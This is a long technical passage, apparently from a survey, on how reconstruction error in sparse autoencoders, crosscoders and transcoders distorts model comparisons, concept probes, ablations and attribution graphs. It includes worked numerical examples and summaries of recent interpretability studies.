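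Most of the 3,176 "chat-only" latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, so some of these concepts were substantially present in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder left out. With BatchTopK, which does not penalise the length of the directions, most of the chat-only latents passed. Examining the error therefore revealed a false difference between the two models that the sparsity penalty had created.

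They also tested how much of the behavioural difference between the models the latents capture. On 512 chat exchanges, they replaced the chat model's activation with combinations of base and chat reconstructions and errors, then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Starting from the base activation, replacing only the reconstruction with the chat model's lowered the KL by 59 percent, and replacing only the error lowered it slightly more.

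Over full responses, the error contained at least as much information about what distinguishes the chat model as the reconstruction did. Even a carefully checked list of chat-specific latents would miss the information in the error. But over the first nine tokens analysed, the chat reconstruction lowered the KL by 78 percent, and replacing only the error lowered it by less than half as much.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models, with about a billion parameters each, to compare stages of training. To follow a latent over time, they estimated how much setting it to zero weakens the model's preference for the correct verb form. They divided the latent's effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its effects at all the checkpoints compared. When two checkpoints are compared, a latent that has the same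 effect at both gets a score of 0.5.

They spliced the reconstructions into the model and found that delta loss was mostly below 0.2 nats, rising to about 0.35 when the checkpoints were very far apart in training. They reasonably took this as evidence that the crosscoders work, but they did not adjust the scores for the remaining differences in reconstruction. Suppose a feature has equal effects at two checkpoints, but the crosscoder retains 90 percent of it at the first and 60 percent at the second. If the measured effects shrink in proportion, the second checkpoint's score would be 0.6/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.40, instead of 0.5.

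A shift of that size would not overturn their clearest examples. One latent for prepositions in Pythia has scores of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at three successive checkpoints. Moderate differences in retention cannot explain such a contrast, but complete shrinkage could, and the L1 penalty in these crosscoders makes that possible. Scores closer to the middle, such as 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, are harder to interpret without knowing the error at each checkpoint.

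The same study compares six languages within one model, BLOOM. For each language, the researchers listed the ten latents with the largest effects on subject–verb agreement, then counted how many each pair of lists shared. By the end of training, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared many latents, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the rest. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this smaller overlap to the more complex agreement systems of Hindi and Arabic.

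Unequal reconstruction could produce the same pattern. The crosscoder's training text had the same mix of languages as BLOOM's training data, so it included less text in the rarer languages, and the crosscoder may have learned fewer latents for them. A latent that covers all six languages might also reconstruct Hindi too weakly to reach the top ten. The linguistic explanation has some independent support, since the important Hindi latents encoded more about verbal aspect and the object of the sentence than the English and French ones did. Measuring content FVU separately for each language would help show how much of the gap comes from the crosscoder.

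Comparing different model families is harder, because their activations differ in dimension and scale and the models tokenize text differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained crosscoders with 131,072 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Five percent of the latents could reconstruct only Llama's activations, and another five percent only Qwen's. They found a Qwen-only latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama-only latent for American exceptionalism.

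To keep one model from dominating the loss, they rescaled the activations so that both models had the same median length, and they excluded from the loss any activation more than twice as long as the median. The exclusion mattered most for Qwen, which had activations up to ten times as long as the median, especially at the first token.

Two models can have activations of equal average length and still differ in FVU. Suppose that the average squared length is 100 in both models, but that the constant mean vector accounts for 20 of this in one model and 60 in the other. The variances are then 80 and 40, so a squared error of 16 in each model gives an FVU of 20 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second. Pooling the two gives 27 percent. Jiralerspong and Bricken report one explained-variance figure, 0.817, for each of their crosscoder designs. Separate figures for Llama and Qwen would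 be more informative for comparing them.

Their main safeguard is a test that bypasses the crosscoder's reconstructions. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a latent's direction, and steered both models with that latent. A language model then judged how similar the results were. The latents for party alignment and American exceptionalism got the highest possible exclusivity score. The test protects well against false differences, though a poor linear map could also produce a high score. It can't detect missed differences because it only covers concepts that have a latent.

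Such misses occurred across repeated training runs. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five runs, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower latents for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two or three. Llama and Qwen were the same in every run, so a latent's absence from one run is not evidence about the model. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a Qwen-only latent means only that Llama has no directly corresponding direction for the concept. Llama may still have the concept.

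A different kind of comparison summarises all the latents in one number. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a network effectively uses. They compute each latent's share pᵢ of the total activity and then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If a few dominate, F is much lower. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active but F was only 5,600. In image classifiers, F roughly doubled with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately misleading inputs, in some simple tasks and fell by up to 60 percent in some harder ones.

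All these shares describe only what the SAE learned. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that poor reconstruction may lower F, and they recommend comparing networks in relative terms, with identical SAE settings. But reconstruction error still differs between networks when the settings are identical. Because their SAEs use an L1 penalty, the scale of the activations also affects the result.

To see how much, take 50 strong features of strength 1.0 and 50 weak ones of strength 0.2, all equally frequent and at right angles to one another. Let the penalty subtract 0.15 from each. A second network has the same features at exactly half the scale:

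| | Strong features | Weak features | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strengths, either network | 5 | 1 | 78 |
| First network, after the penalty | 0.85 | 0.05 | 62 |
| Second network, after the penalty | 0.35 | 0 | 50 |

F depends only on the ratio of strengths, which the first row gives. The second network seems to use 19 percent fewer features than the first, although the two differ only in scale. A comparison of F therefore needs to include each network's reconstruction error. This example does not show that the results on adversarial training are wrong, and a factor of two is much larger than the effect here.

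### Controls, and what each cannot rule out

The most direct control is to compute the same quantity on x, x̂ and e. For a projection or an average, the values for x̂ and e must add up to the value for x. If two models differ on x̂ but not on x, the difference came from the SAEs. Counts do not add up this way, but the researcher can still count the texts in which w·x exceeds a fixed value and compare that count with the one from the latent.

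The accuracy of this control depends on w. If w points partly towards a related concept, all three numbers will partly measure that concept. If a model represents the concept along a curve, no single direction will capture it. Projections also can't be compared directly between models, because a projection of 1.0 in Llama has no fixed equivalent in Qwen. Dividing each projection by its standard deviation on the same texts is one solution, but then a model in which the concept varies more will seem to represent it more weakly.

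The control also requires a concept to test. Following Peng and colleagues' advice to use SAEs for discovery, a researcher can find a candidate difference among the latents, then measure it on x along the latent's direction. This catches false discoveries but misses concepts for which neither SAE has a latent.

A second useful control is to choose SAEs with the same content FVU and the same delta loss, both measured on the texts under study, since SAEs that match on general text may not match on legal documents or Russian. This removes large overall differences in quality, but it cannot ensure that both SAEs retain the same share of one concept, as the difference of 0.03 percentage points in the two-model example shows. Matching the SAEs' error may also require a different L0 for each model, which changes how easily a latent becomes active and therefore changes the counts.

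A result can depend heavily on the particular dictionary, and repeating the analysis with SAEs of several widths and random seeds shows how much. Delisle and Tan count a latent in one training run as shared with a second run if some latent in the second run points in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, only 44 to 68 percent of all latents were shared. Of the 50 latents in GPT-2 with the largest effect on the model's loss, an average of 47 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

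Crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B had the same problem. Only 3 to 4 percent of their top 50 latents were shared between runs, but this rose to between 83 and 93 percent when the first principal component bypassed the crosscoder. Ordinary SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty share 95 to 100 percent of their top 50. Before interpreting a comparison based on a short list of the "most important" latents, researchers should therefore check that the list is similar across runs.

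A gap that changes sign between seeds is clearly unreliable, but a consistent gap could also be false because the SAEs' errors are not independent. The SAEs are trained on the same text and all favor common, strong features, and large SAEs tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones. For example, ten SAEs trained mostly on English could all understate how strongly a model represents a concept in Russian.

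For counts, researchers can also estimate the latent's error rates from a sample of labelled texts. If the latent is active on a share t of the texts that contain the concept and a share q of those that do not, then

true frequency = (measured frequency − q) / (t − q)

Suppose a latent is active on 18.8 percent of one model's answers and 12.8 percent of another's. If t is 0.9 for the first SAE and 0.6 for the second, and q is 0.01 for both, the corrected frequency is 20 percent in each case. The correction fails if t differs between the labelled sample and the texts under study, which is likely when the sample and the texts differ in language, length or subject.

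Finally, a researcher who cannot estimate the missing part can report bounds for it. Bounds based on FVU alone are too wide to use. For the concept with 0.2 percent of the variance and an SAE with an FVU of 20 percent, the error in the average projection could be as large as √(20/0.2) = 10 of the concept's standard deviations. Using x as well makes the bounds considerably narrower. For a count, the lower bound is the share of texts in which the latent is active, and the upper bound adds those in which it is inactive but w·x is above the threshold.

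Suppose these limits are 18 and 20 percent for one model and 12 and 21 percent for another. The gap measured from the latents is six percentage points, but the data are also consistent with no gap or a small gap in the other direction. The limits assume that the latent is never active by mistake and that w is the right direction, so the true uncertainty is larger.

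## Concept detection with features, tested against raw activations

Researchers can use texts labeled for a concept to measure how much information about it is missing from the latents. They train one probe on the latents and another on the raw activation x, then compare the two on new texts. If the probe on x does better, either the SAE lost information about the concept or the probe on the latents used too few of them.

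### Telling lost information from poor selection

Several of the studies below evaluate probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

Probes on latents are usually sparse. The researcher picks the k latents whose average strength differs most between texts with and without the concept, and fits a logistic regression to those alone. The shortfall then has two parts:

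AUC(x) − AUC(k latents) = [AUC(x) − AUC(all latents)] + [AUC(all latents) − AUC(k latents)]

A gap in the first bracket suggests lost information, and a gap in the second comes from selection. The first bracket is less reliable when labelled texts are scarce, because a probe on all latents has tens of thousands of inputs and can overfit. A probe on the reconstruction x̂ has only as many inputs as one on x. Since x̂ = Dz + c, a linear probe with weights w gives

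w·x̂ = (Dᵀw)·z + w·c

which is also a linear probe on the latents z. So if a probe on x̂ works well and one on all latents works badly, the latents contain the information and training failed to find it.

A probe on the reconstruction error e completes the comparison:

| Probes that work well | Probe that works badly | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| x and x̂ | a few latents | too few latents, or the wrong ones |
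| x and e | x̂ | the SAE left the concept out |
| x, x̂ and e | none | both parts contain information about the concept |
| x and x̂ | all latents | too little training data for so many inputs |

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the texts. If an SAE retained 60 percent of a concept's strength on every text, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but a comparison of average strengths with another model would be badly wrong. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that the latent strengths are accurate.

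### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether a sentence is grammatical. The main experiments used the layer 20 activation of Gemma-2-9B on the last token of each text. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from *Gemma Scope* SAEs, which had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents in total. The competing methods were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the raw activations.

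With so many methods, one of them will do best on a given test by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked what a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to the other five methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded only its test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

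They had expected SAE probes to do better with poor training data, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They trained probes on as few as two examples and varied the class balance from 5 to 95 percent. In a separate comparison with logistic regression, they flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example in language, the SAE probe often did worse than logistic regression on x.

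How often SAE probes beat the baselines depends heavily on which baselines are used. SAE probes on the last token beat them on only 2.2 percent of datasets. SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text did so on 19.6 percent, but the baselines still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the share fell to 8.7 percent.

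The main SAE probes used at most 128 latents, so these comparisons do not fully separate the effect of losing information in reconstruction from the effect of selecting only some latents. Preliminary runs suggest that both affect the probes. Probes improved when they used more latents, which is evidence that selection matters. They also improved when the SAE had a higher L0, which normally lowers reconstruction error. Widening the SAE lowers the error too, but made little difference to the probes.

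A latent that detects a concept well can fail on unfamiliar text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. A count based on this latent would therefore underestimate how often French texts mention living rooms. The French phrase might have its own latent, or the information about it might be in the reconstruction error e. A probe on the reconstruction x̂ would help to tell which.

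Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant latents caused such failures. They had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the least relevant ones. In two tasks this raised the AUC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. The main problem seems to be that even the relevant latents respond to a narrower set of texts than their descriptions suggest.

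SAE probes had an advantage in one case. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25 percent of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression on x did. A probe with one input is probably less able to fit the labelling errors. But logistic regression could also find mislabelled sentences, so researchers did not need an SAE to discover the problem.

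In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for harmful intent in users' prompts. They tested whether SAEs would help a detector generalise to prompts unlike its training data. SAEs underperformed linear probes, which needed little compute and worked very well. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

A detector may fall short on unfamiliar prompts because the selected latents respond only to certain phrasings of a harmful request, as the "living room" latent responds only to English. It may also fall short because the part of the activation that all harmful requests share is in the reconstruction error e. If a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ generalises as well as one on the raw activation x, the latents contain the information the detector needs, and the problem is which latents were selected.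 If the probe on x̂ generalises worse, the SAE has probably lost useful information.

### A GPT-2 audit in which selection explains the gap

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested one latent, many latents, all latents and the raw activation on the same task. They gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences about two people, one of whom hands something to the other. The model had to name the recipient, and it failed on 61 sentences. They then trained probes to predict these failures from layer 8, using an SAE with 24,576 latents:

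| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 latent | 0.839 |
| 5 latents | 0.838 |
| 10 latents | 0.837 |
| 20 latents | 0.872 |
| 50 latents | 0.920 |
| 100 latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
| Raw activation, 768 numbers | 0.929 |

The gap between the raw activation and the single latent is 0.090, which splits into

(0.929 − 0.933) + (0.933 − 0.839) = −0.004 + 0.094

Selecting a single latent accounts for the whole gap. The difference of 0.004 between all latents and the raw activation is much smaller than the variation between test folds, which had a standard deviation of about 0.02. So the SAE lost no measurable information about failure, but a probe on one latent missed much of that information.

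The counts explain why. The single latent, which has an automatic label about cryptographic keys, was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 sentences and on 19 of the other 255. A probe that did nothing except check for the word "keys" would have an AUC of

½ × (1 + 42/61 − 3/239) = 0.838

which is nearly identical to the latent's score. The latent detects "keys" and says almost nothing about the other 19 failures.

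Using five or ten latents did not help, probably because the extra ones responded to the same sentences. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked latents by how strongly they differed between failures and successes, and a ranking of this kind tends to put near-duplicates of the best latent at the top. Latents that help with the other failures come further down. (Which latent ranks first also changed when they generated new sentences.)

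This result comes from one task with one dominant clue, a common word, which an SAE should represent well. The same SAE could represent a rarer concept much less accurately. The result also doesn't rule out that e contains information about failure, since the same information can be in both x̂ and e. The test used 300 sentences, which are too few to detect a small loss.

### Random dictionaries that score well

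Latents can detect a concept without matching the features the model uses. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues where all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types reconstructed fairly well but found almost none of the true features, while TopK found nearly all of them.

Reconstruction was a better guide for the same four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, where the artificial features have more realistic correlations. Ranking eight SAEs by explained variance gave almost the same order as ranking them by how closely their latents matched the true features. But the matches could still be poor. A BatchTopK SAE with 20 active latents explained 80 percent of the variance, while the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32. For TopK with 20 active latents, the figures were 90 percent and 0.64.

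Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with random baselines, in which the encoder or decoder stayed at or near its starting values. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is measured by accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city, without altering other facts about it.

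| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with 1 latent | Probing with 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Fully trained SAEs generally do better than the baselines at probing, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong for probing. With five latents, the trained SAE scores 0.349 above guessing and the best baseline scores 0.297 above it. Over two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 of 30 comparisons. But the best baseline also scores well above guessing, so a moderately good probing score is evidently weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's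 features.

The size of the dictionary is part of the reason. Among more than 70,000 random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe uses whichever latent best separates the training texts. This selection can make a random dictionary look meaningful, and it also hid information in the GPT-2 audit.

The cosine limit affects how much the decoder kept near its random start can learn. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random start is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so with a limit of 0.8, a latent can turn towards that feature until their cosine is about 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A limit of 0.95 lowers this maximum to about 0.31. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but the single-latent probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637.

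Descriptions of the latents also scored similarly for trained and near-random SAEs. A language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and the same kind of model then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. Accuracy was 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the one kept near its random start. TopK had done very well in the synthetic test, but on real activations its random baselines were competitive too.

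*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) describes a complementary test in which the language model is random and the SAE is trained normally. The test covers Pythia models of many sizes and several ways of randomising the weights. In many settings, SAEs for the random models had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

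A random transformer has learned nothing about language, but its input is still ordinary text. Each token starts with its own vector, and random layers do not erase all differences between tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a particular word. Such a latent is easy to describe and helps reconstruct the activation. High scores for a trained model may also come partly from latents that only identify words. The study recommends random baselines as a routine check, along with measures of how abstract the latents are.

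These tests also affect comparisons between model families. Even if SAEs for two models have the same FVU and equally clear latents, both dictionaries could consist largely of word detectors, and the comparison would then be mostly about vocabulary. A researcher could run the same comparison on randomised copies of both models, since a difference that also appears between the random copies can't come from anything the models learned.

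### Whether benchmark scores follow reconstruction

On SAEBench, probing scores are only loosely related to reconstruction. In the table above, the SAE with a random decoder left 43 percent of the variance unexplained, twice as much as the one kept near its random start, but it scored higher on probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on their own datasets and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* therefore warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on useful tasks.

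In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) make the problem clearer with an experiment that improves a SAEBench score by discarding information. For Gemma 2 2B, they estimated which directions in the residual stream most influence the final layer, on average, and projected x onto those directions. They then tested probes on a few coordinates of the projected activation, without any SAE. These probes scored higher than probes on a few coordinates of x, even when the projection kept only 768 of 2,304 dimensions.

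A projection cannot add information, so it can improve scores on this test only by making the remaining information easier to find in a few coordinates. The projection also removed some information that the language model uses. With 1,536 dimensions left, loss recovered was 95 percent in layer 12 and 92 percent in layer 20, which is real damage because the scale is lenient.

The same limit on inputs affects claims that an SAE beats the "dense" activation. Noroozi and colleagues designed a new type of SAE that outperformed both existing SAEs and dense activations on SAEBench. But their dense probes used only 1 to 32 coordinates of x, whereas the logistic regression of Kantamneni and colleagues used the full vector. A concept's direction is usually spread across many coordinates, so a probe restricted to a few of them is a weak baseline. Beating it shows that the latents concentrate information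 well, which is useful for interpretation, but not that they contain as much information as x.

Results also depend on which tasks are used. On the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, the new SAE improved only slightly on existing ones, and an existing Matryoshka SAE with 40 active latents did better than it in layer 20. SAEBench's probing test has 36 tasks from a few sources, including product reviews, biographies, news and program code, so an SAE can do well on it and still miss much of what other tasks require.

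Noroozi and colleagues did find that more active latents helped on the larger benchmark, where their SAE with 320 always did better than those with 40, 80 and 160. This agrees with the L0 effect that Kantamneni and colleagues found. Within one SAE design, using more latents per token improves both reconstruction and detection, but a difference in explained variance between designs is a poor predictor of which will detect more concepts.

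### How a change of wording switches latents off

Some measurements use the whole set of active latents to describe a text, and count two texts as similar if their sets overlap. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested whether these sets behave as they should if latents stand for separate properties. In that case, the word "shovel" in "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for a shovel plus some for yellow.

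They built 200 sequences of phrases by adding up to five adjectives to a noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun in each phrase. Typically, 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the plain noun switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The trends were broadly similar across several SAE types and models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In simple artificial data, however, wide enough SAEs came close to adding the two sets together.

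In a TopK SAE, every newly active latent must displace another. In other designs, it is less clear why latents are lost. Among lost latents that had been active at some earlier layer, about 80 percent had scores near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. Many therefore seem to have fallen below their activation threshold without being actively suppressed. A specific latent might also activate in place of a general one, which researchers call feature absorption. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained to reduce absorption, lost latents at similar rates.

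Some of the change may be in the language model. Attention moves information from "yellow" into the activation at "shovel", so x itself is different. To test whether a particular latent was lost in the SAE, a researcher can project both activations onto that latent's direction. If the projection stays the same while the latent switches off, the model still represents that direction and the loss occurred in the SAE.

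A difference in writing style could then look like a difference in content. Suppose a latent for tools is active on 90 percent of tool nouns without adjectives and 60 percent of those with them. If one model adds adjectives to 20 percent of its tool nouns and another to 70 percent, the latent will be active on 84 percent of tool nouns in the first model's text and 69 percent in the second's. A researcher who compared only how often the latent was active would conclude that the second model writes about tools less, even if both mention them equally often.

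Bolik and colleagues also compared the overlap between words' sets of latents with human judgments. The overlap was no better than cosine similarity between raw activations at grouping words into categories such as birds. Within most categories, it had almost no correlation with human judgments of how typical each member is (people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example). Raw activations also match these typicality judgments poorly, so the weak correlation is not entirely due to the SAE.

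### Discovering concepts that nobody specified

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they apply mainly to known concepts. A probe on x needs labelled examples, so a researcher must already know what to look for. An SAE instead produces a list of candidate concepts, and the researcher can select those that predict some outcome. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most valuable for discovering concepts in this way.

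In the main example, researchers train an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, select latents that predict how many readers engage with a headline, and ask a language model to describe the concept behind each latent. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, word counts or directly prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

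Incomplete latents do less harm here because the researcher can check each hypothesis without them. Suppose a latent leads the researcher to hypothesize that headlines about protests attract more readers. The researcher has people or a language model label every headline for whether it is about a protest, then tests whether the labels predict engagement. Even if the latent missed half of the protest headlines, the labels would include them. Concept detection has no such second step, so the texts that the latent misses are not recovered.

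This defence protects only what the later check covers:

| Claim based on latents | Protected? |
|---|---|
| Headlines about protests attract more readers | Yes, after labelling the headlines |
| Model A mentions costs more often than model B | Yes, if both frequencies come from the labels |
| Model A represents costs more strongly than model B | No, because labels describe the text and not the activation |
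| The model plans a rhyme before writing the line | Only if an experiment on the model confirms it |
| Models A and B differ in 40 ways | No, because differences without a latent are missing |
| The model has no representation of a concept | No, because the concept may be in e |

Differences that an SAE misses matter when researchers compare how many differences they found in each pair of models. Suppose two pairs each differ in 100 ways, and the SAE has latents for 60 of those in the first pair and 30 in the second. Even if researchers confirmed all 90, the first pair would seem to differ twice as much as the second.

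Missed discoveries matter more in a safety audit than in a search for ideas about what makes headlines popular. Any useful finding will do in the headline search, but in an audit the one undesirable behaviour without a latent could be the most important. Peng and colleagues include auditing among the promising uses of SAEs, and an SAE can help by suggesting behaviours that nobody thought to test. But if an audit finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how complete the SAE's coverage is.

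Researchers can estimate that coverage by planting known differences. For example, they could fine-tune copies of a model to have 20 unusual behaviors and count how many the SAE pipeline detects without prior information about them. If it detects 12, its coverage of behaviors like these is roughly 60 percent. The estimate would probably be too high for differences that are rarer or subtler than the planted ones, because SAEs learn common and strong features first.

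## Ablation, circuits and steering when part of the activation is unexplained

A probe can show that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change a latent and observe the model's output. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, while steering pushes the activation along the latent's direction. In both cases, researchers must decide how to handle the reconstruction error, e.

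### Two ways to remove a latent

Latent j, with strength z_j and direction d_j, contributes the vector z_j d_j to the reconstruction. One way to ablate it is to splice in x̂ and set the latent to zero, which changes the activation from x̂ to x̂ − z_j d_j. The other is to subtract the same vector from the original activation, which changes it from x to x − z_j d_j and leaves e in place. If f stands for the rest of the model together with the output of interest, the two measured effects are

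f(x̂) − f(x̂ − z_j d_j)  (without e)

f(x) − f(x − z_j d_j)  (with e)

If f were linear, these would be equal, because only the removed vector would matter. Later layers are not linear, so the starting point matters too. Suppose a later unit reads a number u from the activation. The latent contributes 2 to u, e contributes another 2, and nothing else contributes. Here are three forms the unit could take:

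| Output of the later unit | Effect with e | Effect without e |
|---|---|---|
| u | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| u − 3, or zero if that is negative | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| u, but never more than 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The unit with a threshold becomes active only when both contributions are present, so if e is left out, ablation makes the latent look irrelevant. Either contribution alone is enough to bring the capped unit to its cap, so if e is left out, ablation makes the latent look essential, although the original model would give the same output without the latent.

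A researcher who wants to know what the original model does should therefore keep e. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) do this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, and note that it also lets them compare different SAEs from the same starting activation. Delisle and Tan leave e out. They define a latent's importance as the rise in loss from zeroing that latent in a spliced reconstruction, so they measure its role in a model whose predictions are already somewhat worse than the original's.

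Keeping e does not remove the bias caused by incomplete reconstruction. If a latent captures 60 percent of a concept, subtracting the latent's contribution leaves the other 40 percent in the activation. Ablation would look 1.5 times as harmful in a second model whose SAE captures 90 percent, even if both models relied on the concept equally and all later layers were linear.

### Error nodes in sparse feature circuits

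Marks and colleagues keep e as a node in their circuits, next to the latents. They score each node by how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" would change if the node took its value from a paired input, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". They keep the nodes above a chosen threshold, set all others to their average values and compute

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

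where m is the model's average preference between the verb forms, and "nothing" means that every node is at its average.

In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance. But this count understates the size of circuits with error nodes, because an error node is a vector of 512 numbers and a latent is a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Leaving out the residual-stream errors limited how well any circuit could perform, however many latents it had. Leaving out the attention and MLP errors reduced performance less.

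The errors were not enough for the task on their own either, since ablating a few nodes from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even with all the errors left in place. Choosing the verb therefore seems to require both parts of the activation, as in the earlier example of the unit with a threshold.

Circuits small enough to read explain much less. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes, including some error nodes. Their annotations describe how the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, carries this information past the clause, and promotes a matching verb. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's preference for the matching verb. Marks and colleagues also found that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect when the SAEs were better, and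 suggest that this share could measure SAE quality.

Reconstruction error did little harm in one practical application. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They inspected the 67 latents in its circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 percent, where 50 percent is chance, and its accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. Ablating latents leaves the error nodes in the model, so e evidently contained little of the gender information that the classifier relied on. But gender is a common concept in biographies, and a rarer unwanted signal could be mostly in e.

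### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to larger models, using cross-layer transcoders. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts an MLP layer's output. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The error is the difference between an MLP's true output and the prediction.

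Replacing every MLP in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, and leaving out the errors, kept the most likely next token the same on 50 percent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. Errors also compound, since each layer receives input distorted by earlier errors.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back as constants when explaining the model's behaviour on a single prompt. They also freeze attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values for that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, and each latent's input, before the threshold is applied, is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. *circuit-tracer*, a public Python package, computes these contributions for models that have trained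 transcoders.

An error node in such a graph has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so researchers can see how much it contributes to a later latent but cannot trace what produced it. Even moderate contributions from errors compound along a path. If all contributions are positive and errors supply 30 percent of the input to every latent, then after three steps back, researchers can trace only 0.7³, or 34 percent, of the final latent's input without going through an error.

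Exact agreement with the original output is not evidence that a graph is right, because the errors would produce the same agreement even if the transcoder predicted nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed latents in the original model and checked whether later latents and the output responded as the graph predicted. The results were broadly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. They kept the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so they could not detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

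When they suppress a group of latents, they usually set each one to the negative of its original activation instead of zero. Incomplete reconstruction is a good reason to do this. If a latent captures 0.6 of a component of 1.0, zeroing it leaves 0.4, while reversing it leaves −0.2 by subtracting 1.2. Reversal makes a latent's role easier to see, but the size of the effect no longer measures how much the model normally relies on that latent.

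### Circuits with no error term

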